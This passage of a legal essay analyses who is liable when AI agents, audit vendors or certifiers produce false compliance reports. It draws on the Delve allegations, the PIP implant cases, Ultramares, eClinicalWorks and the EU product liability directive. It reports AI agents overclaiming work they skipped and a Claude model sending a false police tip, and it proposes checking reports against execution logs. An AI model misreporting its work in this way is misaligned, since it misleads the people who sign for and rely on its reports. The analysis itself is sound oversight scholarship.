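Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports, and that the pre-filled minutes were templates for customers to edit. It adds that reports overlap because customers adopt a standard set of controls. This answer is reasonable for the shared descriptions but less convincing for the test results, because Delve also says that customers receive a draft report before the auditors do their independent testing. That would explain the early drafts, but not why they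 already contained results.

Accorp, an audit firm that DeepDelver names, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it has little bearing on whether the documents are genuine. Kaushik also apologised for falling short of the company's own standards, said Delve was dropping some audit firms, and offered customers free repeat audits. None of this amounts to an admission that reports were false. The Tech (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

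AI seems to have played a small part. DeepDelver complains that the product had almost no AI and that customers mostly clicked through forms Delve had already filled in. If the allegations are true, the false test results came from an ordinary template, not an AI agent. The exception is a tool that answered security questionnaires from prospective buyers. It answered about 70% of the questions DeepDelver's company received. Because it drew on the company's inaccurate policies, it described a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack) that had never taken place. Kaushik cites the same 70% as evidence that Delve's AI works.

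### The lawsuit and the accountants' response

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, but Delve is a defendant in at least one lawsuit. In March, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, used LiteLLM and confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the incident had affected those experts' personal information.

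In April, two people filed a class action in a Texas federal court against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, reports that LiteLLM had obtained a SOC 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard, through Delve and displayed them on its website. The plaintiffs allege that the certifications were based on fabricated evidence, and that users such as Mercor took them as a sign of sound security.

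Mercor was not Delve's customer, so the plaintiffs have only an indirect connection to the report they complain about. They also have to connect the report to the theft. The attackers got in by compromising the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, so the plaintiffs would need to show that an honest audit would have led LiteLLM to protect those credentials better. That is plausible, since auditors routinely test access controls, but nobody has proved it. After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and announced that it would get certified again through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission, although a company with sound controls might have done the same to reassure its users.

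The accountants' institute responded through peer review, in which CPAs examine other firms' work. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, a reviewer who sees signs of trouble will often compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 audits. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits probably fail to meet professional standards, whether or not the clients' controls worked. The institute planned to contact reviewers early in the process from 1 June 2026.

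Comparing reports with one another should work well for detecting templates, but not for detecting text from a language model, which can easily write five different accounts of tests that nobody ran. To catch those, reviewers would have to trace some results back to the evidence. Peer review also covers only the accountants, not the vendor that may have written the conclusions.

Stricter rules are coming slowly. New guidance on auditor independence was due to take effect on 15 June, according to Journal of Accountancy. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) notes that proposed changes to the attestation standards, including stronger provisions on evidence, were not yet final in late August.

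### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law required a certifier, known as a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system before it could sell them, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV.

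TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take every step necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's role was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when they could claim damages.

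Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because TÜV had had no such warning. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and told a lower court to reconsider whether TÜV had breached its duties.

French courts were more generous to the women, though not consistently. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women, or €60 million in all. In 2018 France's highest civil court set aside an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. One issue was whether TÜV should have noticed from purchasing records that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made.

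The national results differ partly because French law lets people claim for damage caused by almost any kind of fault, while a claim under German law depends on whether the rule the defendant broke was meant to protect the claimant. The courts also disagreed about how closely a certifier has to look before it can claim to have seen no warning. European legislators have since settled part of that disagreement for medical devices. Under the regulation that replaced the old directive, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

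### Why courts limit who can sue

The women with PIP implants complained of bodily harm. People who rely on audit reports usually lose only money, and courts are much less willing to make a careless auditor compensate them. An audit report costs nothing to copy, so it can reach thousands of strangers who paid the auditor nothing, and any of them might lose a fortune by relying on it.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer and gave it 32 signed copies to show to banks and other creditors. The accounts put the company's net worth at about $1 million, but it was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender, relied on one of the copies and lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate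 time to an indeterminate class".

Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had allowed a buyer of beans to sue the weighers who overstated the shipment's weight, although the seller had hired them. The weighers knew that this buyer would pay for the shipment according to their certificate. Their liability could not exceed the price of the missing beans.

Many American courts now take a middle course based on section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to the person it meant to guide and to a limited group that it knew its client would pass the information to. The business doesn't need to know the names of the people in that group, but their loss must come from the kind of transaction it knew about, or one much like it.

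California adopted this approach for negligent misrepresentation in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), after investors lost money in the computer maker Osborne. The court reasoned that the client controls its accounts and the auditor only checks them, so making the auditor pay for the whole collapse would be unfair. It also thought professional investors could protect themselves by doing their own research or paying for their own audit.

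England's leading case is *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, relying partly on accounts that showed a profit when they should have shown a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company, but Caparo had used it to decide whether to buy shares. To recover losses from an auditor, an investor generally has to show that the auditor knew who would receive the statement and for what purpose.

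Suppose the defence contractor with 110 security requirements had hired an accounting firm, and the firm had carelessly reported that every control worked. The table shows the likely legal position of three people who lost money by relying on that report.

| Rule | A customer the auditor knew would receive it | A later customer who got it from the sales team | A bank that saw a badge on the website |
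|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Only if the auditor dealt with it directly or nearly so | No | No |
| Section 552 and *Bily* | Yes | Probably, if the auditor knew the report would go to prospective customers | No |
| *Caparo* | Yes | Arguable | No |

SOC 2 auditors are closer to the bean weighers than to the auditors in *Caparo*, because SOC 2 reports exist to help outsiders decide whether to trust a supplier. The profession's rules also restrict the report to specified parties who understand the system. This largely addresses Cardozo's fear, since an auditor who knows the audience can charge for the risk, insure against it or cap it by contract. People outside that group still bear their own losses.

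New Jersey's highest court went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), letting a wide range of foreseeable users of an audit sue the auditor, reasoning that auditors could buy insurance and pass on the cost. The state legislature overturned the rule in 1995. Section 552 is the better compromise for security reports, but it depends on auditors being honest about who will read the reports. A firm that knows its client will send the report to every prospective customer shouldn't escape those customers' claims by printing "restricted" on the cover.

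Bodily injury is different because it naturally limits the number of claims. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Only those on board could be injured, no matter how many people read the certificate.

Limits on who may sue do not apply to regulators. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each holder every year. According to the Federal Trade Commission, it had skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its false claim was about work it had done, much like an AI agent's false completion claim. The agency did not have to show that any website had mishandled data.

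### A declaration that the maker signs alone

European product law also requires manufacturers to sign an EU declaration of conformity before selling many kinds of product, from toys to medical devices. The declaration identifies the product and states that it meets the relevant laws. The standard form adds that the manufacturer issues it under its "sole responsibility". A notified body's certificate may support the declaration, but the manufacturer cannot use it to pass on that responsibility. Many products don't involve a notified body.

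The EU's AI Act likewise requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can get credit, to sign a declaration of compliance and keep it for ten years. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Most providers of these systems will assess their own compliance, although some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body. A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

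These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that checks a company's security controls would probably not count as high-risk itself. The declaration is more likely to matter when a provider uses an agent to test a hiring system and write its technical file. If the agent runs two-thirds of the accuracy tests but reports that it ran them all, the provider may sign a declaration that the system complies when it does not. The provider could not shift responsibility to the agent, the agent's developer or an adviser who approved the file.

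This makes it easy to find the responsible company, but it doesn't guarantee that injured people will be compensated. PIP also signed for its implants, and patients could recover little from it once it had no money. The AI Act's declaration also doesn't by itself give an injured person a claim for damages. That claim has to come from national law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### When an agent drafts the evidence

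Suppose the contractor's agent checks 72 requirements, invents test results for the other 38 and gives the whole file to an outside auditor. The auditor is in much the same position as TÜV, which examined the quality system of a company that was deceiving it. But everyone at the contractor may be unaware of the deception.

If the rule in *Schmitt* applied, the auditor could accept the file until something suggested that it was wrong. Thirty-eight test results with the same timestamp would be enough, and so would an earlier file from the same agent that turned out to be false. Published research on how often agents overclaim probably wouldn't be enough, because the EU Court was referring to evidence about the particular device.

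American attestation standards require more of a SOC 2 auditor, who must obtain enough evidence to support an opinion even when nothing looks suspicious. An agent's statement that it tested a control is still only the client's word, though it sounds more convincing. Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed audit may already rely too much on asking the client questions, and reading an agent's summary is little better. An auditor who relied only on such a summary would probably be negligent, and customers the auditor knew would receive the report could sue under section 552.

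Under the declaration model, the auditor's failings would not reduce the contractor's liability. The contractor chose the agent, had the log, and signed for the result. Starting with the contractor is sensible because it could have found the gap more easily than anyone else. But if it alone were liable, the auditor would have little reason to look beyond the agent's summary. Customers indirectly pay for the auditor's second opinion, so the auditor and the contractor should each be liable for their own part.

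### When an agent drafts the auditor's opinion

An agent that works for the auditor can do more damage. If it writes "we inspected the configuration of 25 servers" when nobody inspected any, the partner who signs the report adopts a false account of the firm's own work. DeepDelver accuses Delve and its auditors of something similar, but involving a template instead of an agent.

*Ultramares* is much harsher on false certification than its reputation suggests. The lender lost its negligence claim, but Cardozo let it take a fraud claim to a jury. The accountants had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched the company's books. If it did not, their belief that it did was no defense. Cardozo added that a jury could infer fraud from carelessness serious enough to suggest that the accountants did not genuinely believe what they certified.

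The same reasoning would apply to a firm that signs an agent's account of tests without checking whether the tests took place. The limits on negligence claims would not protect the firm, because strangers can sue for fraud when the auditor had reason to expect them to rely on the report. Even the bank in the table might have a claim if it could show that it had relied on the auditor's statement and not just on a badge.

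A firm that had tested its agent carefully, compared a sample of the agent's reports with the logs and found no problems would have a good defence to a fraud claim, because it believed the statement and had grounds to believe it. It might not have been negligent either.

The auditor's independence is also at risk. If one vendor's agent assembles the client's evidence and then drafts the auditor's conclusion, any false claim in the evidence is likely to reappear in the conclusion. Even agents from separate vendors may run on the same model and may skip the same checks for both client and auditor. The independence rules in the Journal of Accountancy deal mainly with money, influence and control, so an auditor could satisfy all of them while using the same model as the client. Audit firms should at least find out whether they and their clients use the same model.

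### What the company that displays the report owes

A company that puts a SOC 2 badge on its website or sends the report to a buyer makes its own statement. If that statement is false, the company can be liable for negligent misrepresentation on the same basis as Air Canada was for its chatbot, and for fraud if it knew. IANS, a security research firm, warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications.

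How much a Delve customer knew would depend on which part of the report was false. An employee can't easily tell whether an accountant in another country tested a control properly, and may reasonably trust a report that the company paid for. But a founder who approves the minutes of a board meeting knows whether the board met. DeepDelver admits that colleagues adopted policies they knew to be untrue because they had no time to rewrite them. They later saw that the questionnaire tool had given false answers to a prospective buyer, and kept quiet to save the deal. If a buyer lost money as a result, fraud would be much easier to prove than in a case against a customer who simply believed the auditor.

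A customer's position also changes over time. After the leak, Kaushik wrote to customers, "I personally assure you that you are in compliance". A small company might have been entitled to accept that in January. After the detailed allegations in March, a company that left the badge up without checking was taking a clear risk, as MORSECORP did when it kept its old score on file. IANS advised Delve's customers to find out where they had used the reports and to narrow or withdraw their security claims until someone had validated them. Customers should also warn buyers who still rely on the old report, because removing a badge does not inform a buyer who already has the PDF.

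The company may owe a separate duty to people who never saw the report. In 2024 a federal court in California let consumers pursue a negligence claim against Accellion, whose file transfer software allegedly had flaws that exposed their data, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024). The court decided only that the consumers had plausibly alleged a duty of care, and the case is not about certificates. The ruling still helps people like the plaintiffs in the Mercor suit, who probably never read a SOC 2 report and would struggle to prove they relied on one. They can argue instead that the software company had a duty to take reasonable care over security. The company could use an honest audit to help show it had taken that care, but not a report full of invented tests.

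## When the developer of the software answers

A company can violate the False Claims Act without billing the government itself. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells medical records software, settled a case over payments claimed by its customers, doctors who had attested to using certified software. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had deceived the certifier and so caused the doctors to make false attestations unknowingly.

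The same theory could matter to the defence contractor with 110 requirements. If everyone at the contractor honestly believed the agent's report, the government can recover little from the contractor and might instead try to recover from the company that made the agent.

### Sixteen drug codes

Under a 2009 law, the US government paid doctors to adopt certified records software. Developers had to attest that their products met federal criteria and then pass tests by an approved outside body. One criterion required the software to look up standard drug codes in a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, eClinicalWorks typed in only the 16 codes used in the tests. The government also alleged that the software's audit log did not accurately record users' actions.

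The company and three of its founders were jointly responsible for paying $154.92 million. One of its software developers paid another $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks to customers, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. By the time a rival, NextGen, settled for $31 million, the federal prosecutor's office in Vermont had resolved five investigations of medical-records companies, according to the Justice Department.

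### How a developer causes someone else's false claim

In 2018 three IT specialists who support medical practices in Georgia sued eClinicalWorks as whistleblowers over a newer version of its software. They alleged that an outsider could read and change patient records without a password, among other flaws. By then the government had dropped testing for some criteria, and the certifier had to accept the developer's own attestation.

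In June 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia ruled in *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* that a jury could hear the main claim. According to the order, eClinicalWorks attested that its software met the criteria, and the certifier approved it. Doctors bought the software and attested to using a certified product, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid them more as a result. If the company's attestation was fraudulent, it caused the doctors' false claims, even though the doctors had done nothing knowingly wrong.

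An AI developer would probably try several of eClinicalWorks's defences. The company argued that experts could reasonably disagree about whether its software complied, but Judge Marc Treadwell found the criteria precise enough for qualified people to check. The company also blamed the way customers used the product. Treadwell replied that when the flaw is in the design, blaming users "does not exonerate, it inculpates". He added that developers vouch for compliance with every criterion, including those that nobody tests.

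The company said its compliance efforts showed that it had not acted knowingly. The 2017 settlement had required it to hire an outside overseer of its software quality. In November 2017 the company certified in writing that the new version met the criteria. A month later the overseer reported that it could not tell whether the version met them, because the company had done only the minimum testing needed to pass certification. The company's security team later gave the overseer information suggesting that one problem still affected 1.6% of customers, but the overseer found that it affected about 93%.

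Finally, the company pointed out that the government had kept paying and never withdrawn the certificate. Treadwell thought a jury could still find the attestation material, partly because the payments went to innocent doctors and partly because the government had repeatedly pressed the company to fix the flaws.

The whistleblowers based the loss on what Medicare would have paid if it had known that the software did not qualify. Using certified software accounted for at least a quarter of a doctor's performance score. From 2021 a doctor needed more than 75 points out of 100 for a bonus, so a doctor with no points in that category could not earn one. Treadwell rejected the argument that the software was still useful to doctors, because Medicare had paid the bonuses for certified software. One estimate put the improper payments at up to $388 million. By June 2026 the whistleblowers were claiming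 $106.2 million before tripling, according to the same court's sanctions order in *United States ex rel. Permenter v. eClinicalWorks, LLC* (2026).

The whistleblowers also argued that the software broke the security rules for health data under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and that every Medicare bill from a practice that used it was therefore false. This second claim failed because eClinicalWorks had never attested to HIPAA compliance to get its certificate, and each practice was responsible for its own compliance. To hold a developer liable for a false certification that its faulty product contributed to, a plaintiff has to identify a fraud by the developer and connect it to the payment.

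The case settled on confidential terms in the middle of the trial in late July 2026, according to *$2M fine for law firms over ‘widespread, long-running cover-up’ in Georgia case* (Manins, 2026). Treadwell had already sanctioned eClinicalWorks four times for withholding evidence, including consultants' work that confirmed some of the allegations. Two law firms that had defended the company agreed to pay $2 million. The plaintiffs' fees and costs for obtaining the hidden material came to more than $1.5 million. A plaintiff suing an AI developer over how it trained a model would also depend on the defendant's records.

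### A model trained to look successful

A model that overclaims because its graders rewarded convincing reports does well when someone checks it in the expected way and can fail elsewhere, like software that contains only the 16 drug codes on the test. But someone at eClinicalWorks allegedly entered those codes in order to pass. A lawyer for the company later said the 2017 case was about software designed "intentionally to cheat a testing protocol". An AI developer may never have wanted its model to overclaim, and may have spent money trying to stop it. The case would be a good precedent only against a developer that deliberately trained its model to pass a particular evaluation, for example by adding the answers to the training data.

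The Georgia case is a closer match because the whistleblowers had to show only that the company made a false attestation knowingly or recklessly, not that it planned to cheat. AI developers know that their models sometimes overclaim, but the developer of a general-purpose model has usually attested nothing to the Pentagon about the contractor's security. Under CMMC, the contractor makes that attestation. The developer's position is more like that of eClinicalWorks on the HIPAA claim, which failed.

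A vendor that sells a compliance agent to defence contractors faces a greater risk of liability. Suppose it advertises that the agent "verifies all 110 requirements", although its own records show that the agent often stops at about 72. The vendor has made a specific false statement, and it knows that customers will use the results to win government contracts. The government could argue that the vendor caused the contractor's false claims, even if the contractor believed they were true.

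The vendor would answer that the contractor had its own duty to gather evidence before signing. This argument is stronger than it would have been for eClinicalWorks, because the contractor could have opened the execution log, whereas a family doctor has no practical way to test whether records software encrypts its files properly.

### Defects in design and warnings

Someone harmed by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that anyone lied or was careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains how American product liability might apply to AI agents. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a good batch. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions. Liability is usually strict, but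 in design cases courts may ask whether a safer design was available, which resembles a negligence inquiry.

A customer whose agent overclaims would probably argue that the design is defective, since every copy of a model has the same fault. The obvious safer design is a separate program that compares the agent's report with its log and blocks the claim "110 verified" when the log has entries for only 72. Such a program should be cheap for a numbered list of requirements. It would be less useful for an open-ended review, because a log entry for a file does not prove that the agent examined the file properly.

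American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software might be one when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, as long as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. An overclaim such as "I verified all 110" is hard to place in either category, because it is false information that the agent produced by failing to do its job.

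Gabison and Xian think that as agents gain autonomy they become more like services, for which negligence is the usual test. They also set out the economic case for strict liability, that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Users may be unable to detect a defect in a model, let alone repair it. Developers reply that they cannot price risks that depend on what each customer does with the product. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and customers could divide those risks by contract, but only after legislators and courts have clarified who bears them by default.

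### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. This includes AI systems, whose providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026.

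A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains how the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that hid its test results as eClinicalWorks did would therefore risk a finding that its product was defective. American judges can impose similar penalties, but Treadwell declined to enter judgment against eClinicalWorks because the damages were potentially so large.

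Several countries are late in adopting the new rules. By the end of November Croatia had passed its law, but Austria had published only a ministerial draft, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament. The rules apply only to products that come onto the market from 9 December, so courts will not rule on them for some time.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to invented examples of false completion claims.

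| What the agent falsely reported | Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| It had tested the alarm on an infusion pump | A patient's injury | Yes |
| It had verified a backup of family photographs | Photographs that cannot be recovered for free | Yes |
| It had verified a backup of customer records | A company's data | No |
| It had checked a fund's accounts | A saver's money | No |
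| It had checked 110 security requirements | A contractor's lost business | No |

Even in the first two rows, the claimant would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The injured patient would probably find it simpler to sue the pump's maker. The agent's developer could also argue that the report was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The patient's best reply would be that the agent is software and that failing to run the test was a defect in how it worked. It is unclear how a court would decide.

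### Why financial losses usually fall outside

A false completion claim typically causes pure economic loss, such as a repayment, a cancelled contract or the cost of redoing the checks. Under the directive, such losses should not trigger liability by themselves. The directive does not affect claims under other laws, including national contract law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025.

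American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which defective turbines disabled several oil tankers. The companies that chartered the ships wanted the turbine maker to pay for repairs and lost income. The Supreme Court refused because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties, insurance and price, and that a manufacturer could otherwise face claims from everyone whose business suffered. The case arose under maritime law, but most states follow a version of the rule.

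The reasoning fits the contractor fairly well, since it could have bargained for a warranty that the agent would report its work accurately. It fits a small business less well, because a large developer is unlikely to change its standard terms for one customer. It gives no help to a relying party, such as a customer, who never dealt with the developer and so could not have negotiated anything.

The rule does not usually bar claims for fraud, and many states also allow claims for negligent misrepresentation. In Illinois, for example, a business can recover financial loss from a defendant whose business is supplying information to guide others' transactions. A vendor whose product delivers security audits looks more like a supplier of information than a turbine maker does. But the contractor would still have to show that the agent's report legally counts as the vendor's statement and that relying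 on it was reasonable, and the vendor's contract may make both difficult to show.

### What developers' terms allow

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 contract terms limited what a customer could recover. OpenAI's terms for individual users required them to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms likewise made the customer responsible for deciding whether output needed human review, and generally capped liability at the previous 12 months' fees. Both companies excluded lost profits. Developers revise their terms often, and large customers may negotiate better ones.

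Suppose the contractor had paid $6,000 for a year's use of the agent and then had to repay the Pentagon $120,000. If the developer's liability were capped at 12 months' fees, the contractor could recover at most $6,000, or 5% of its loss. To recover even that, it would have to show that the developer had broken a promise, which is hard when their contract required the contractor to check the output.

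These caps are defensible for a general-purpose model. A developer that charges $6,000 cannot insure every contract its customers might lose, and raising prices to cover those losses would also affect customers who use the model for low-risk work. The caps are harder to defend for a product sold specifically to verify compliance, because the product is of little use if the customer must repeat all 110 checks before relying on its report.

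The terms do not bind outsiders such as the Pentagon, which never agreed to them. American courts are also generally reluctant to let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. Under Austria's draft law on the EU directive, manufacturers could not exclude or limit their liability in advance, so a $100 cap would not apply to an injured patient's claim.

### System cards as warnings and as evidence

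A developer accused of failing to warn would probably cite its system card in its defense. Anthropic discloses in its cards that its models sometimes pass on unverified claims and misreport their work. A contractor that knew this and still relied on an unchecked report would have a weak case.

But a warning has to reach the people who need it, in a form they can use. A compliance lead is unlikely to read a long technical document, especially if the company bought the agent from a vendor that never mentioned the underlying model. The figures in a card can also reassure readers who should be alarmed, as Anthropic's very low classifier rates might. A more useful warning, such as "72 of 110 requirements have log entries", would appear beside the report. Under American law, a warning is generally not a substitute for a safer design if that design was reasonable.

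The same card helps the claimant prove that the developer could foresee the harm, because a developer that has measured false completion claims cannot plausibly say it did not expect more of them. In Europe the card would also undermine the development-risks defence, which protects a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

This might seem to punish developers for candor, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to publish less. The incentive to stay silent is real under the False Claims Act, where liability depends on what the defendant knew. It is weaker in negligence, because a developer that never tested for a well-known fault was careless too. Outsiders have also now published their own measurements of overclaiming, so silence would not give a developer much of an excuse. Courts could further reduce the incentive to stay silent by giving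 real weight to a specific, prominent warning and very little to a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

### Foreseeable uses and the UK statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement distinguishes between companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath many products, and companies that build applications. According to the trade report *AI liability clarified?*, foundation model developers will seldom be liable for harm from uses they could not foresee. An application developer may owe a duty of care if it knows the context in which customers will use its product. Neither the developer nor a professional who used the AI will normally be liable for harm caused when an independent wrongdoer misuses it.

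Under this approach, the vendor of a compliance agent is more exposed to liability than the developer of the model inside it, because the vendor knows that customers will use the reports to support attestations. But that use may be foreseeable to the model's developer too, since developers sell agents for reviewing code and documents, and people often review things to certify them to somebody else.

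Because the contractor's loss is financial, the developer would be liable only if it had taken responsibility for the report and the loss was foreseeable. A developer whose terms tell customers to verify everything has tried to avoid that responsibility. The contractor would have a better argument against a vendor that had promised reliable audits.

### Shadow principals

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the usual account of an AI agent, in which one business gives instructions and the agent carries them out, leaves out the developer. The agent acts on the user's behalf, but the company that designed it keeps a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over what it does. Lee calls such companies shadow principals and argues that agency law does not deal with them adequately, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

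Overclaiming illustrates the problem. The developer's training influenced what the contractor's agent did when the task became tedious, including whether it disclosed that it had stopped. The contractor could not see or negotiate over that influence, which may change whenever the developer replaces the model.

Lee also describes the developer's influence as incomplete, which makes it hard to base liability on. The contractor chose the task, wrote the instructions, set the deadline and decided whether to read the log. Treating the developer as a full principal would make it liable for choices it never knew about. It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for what it controls, such as a training process that rewards false reports, and the deployer for how it used and supervised the agent.

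### The FTC's reversal in Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission briefly took a broader view of developers' responsibility. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of giving its subscribers the means to deceive consumers. One feature wrote customer reviews and could add specific details the subscriber had never supplied. An order that December barred Rytr from offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He was chair when the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not alleged a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

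The FTC is therefore unlikely, for now, to pursue a developer just because customers could use its product to deceive people. But the Rytr case is an imperfect guide to overclaiming, because a subscriber who posts an invented review presumably knows that no customer wrote it, while an agent that overclaims misleads its own user.

Developers also remain responsible for their own advertising after the reversal. DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A vendor that promises complete security checks without measuring how often its agent skips them would be taking a similar risk.

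### When the developer is also the deployer

Disputes over who should answer for an agent are simpler when one company fills every role. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic included the episode in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on what its models had done on real websites during its own testing and work. The police system marked the tip as spam. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

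Anthropic both trained and ran the model, so it could not blame a careless customer or rely on a contract that required someone else to check the output. If the tip had led the police to an innocent person, that person's claim would have been against Anthropic. A court would still have had to decide whether the company was careless, since nobody there appears to have meant to mislead the police.

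The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would extend developers' liability to unintended things their models do to third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Philadelphia tip fits that description. An overclaim is less certain to qualify, because the agent makes its false report to its own user, and the third party suffers only after a person has signed and filed it. Unless the final text addresses that step, developers would argue that the signer's attestation caused the harm. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not start until 18 months after it became law.

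## How a signer can check an agent's claim

Developers' contracts usually leave customers to check an agent's output. An officer who has to sign for 110 security requirements would gain little from using an agent if they repeated all of its work. Comparing the agent's report with the execution log takes less effort, and it works as long as the agent could not write the log itself.

### What an execution log proves

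A log entry showing that the agent requested a firewall's configuration file and received its contents proves that it opened the file. An entry for a test proves that the test ran and gave a particular result. If the log is complete, missing entries are also evidence, so if 38 requirements have no entries, the agent did not check them.

None of this proves that the agent did the work well. It may have ignored most of the file, or run a test that any system would pass. On OverclaimBench, agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect still failed to report it about one time in six. Even when the log shows that the agent did a check, someone who understands security still has to decide whether the check was adequate.

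Inspecting the finished system has a different weakness, because controls can work even if nobody checked them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites research by Cao and colleagues on customer-service agents. The agents had broken a procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark counted as successes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also warns that pass-or-fail scores can hide shortcuts and even dangerous actions.

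### Matching a report to the log

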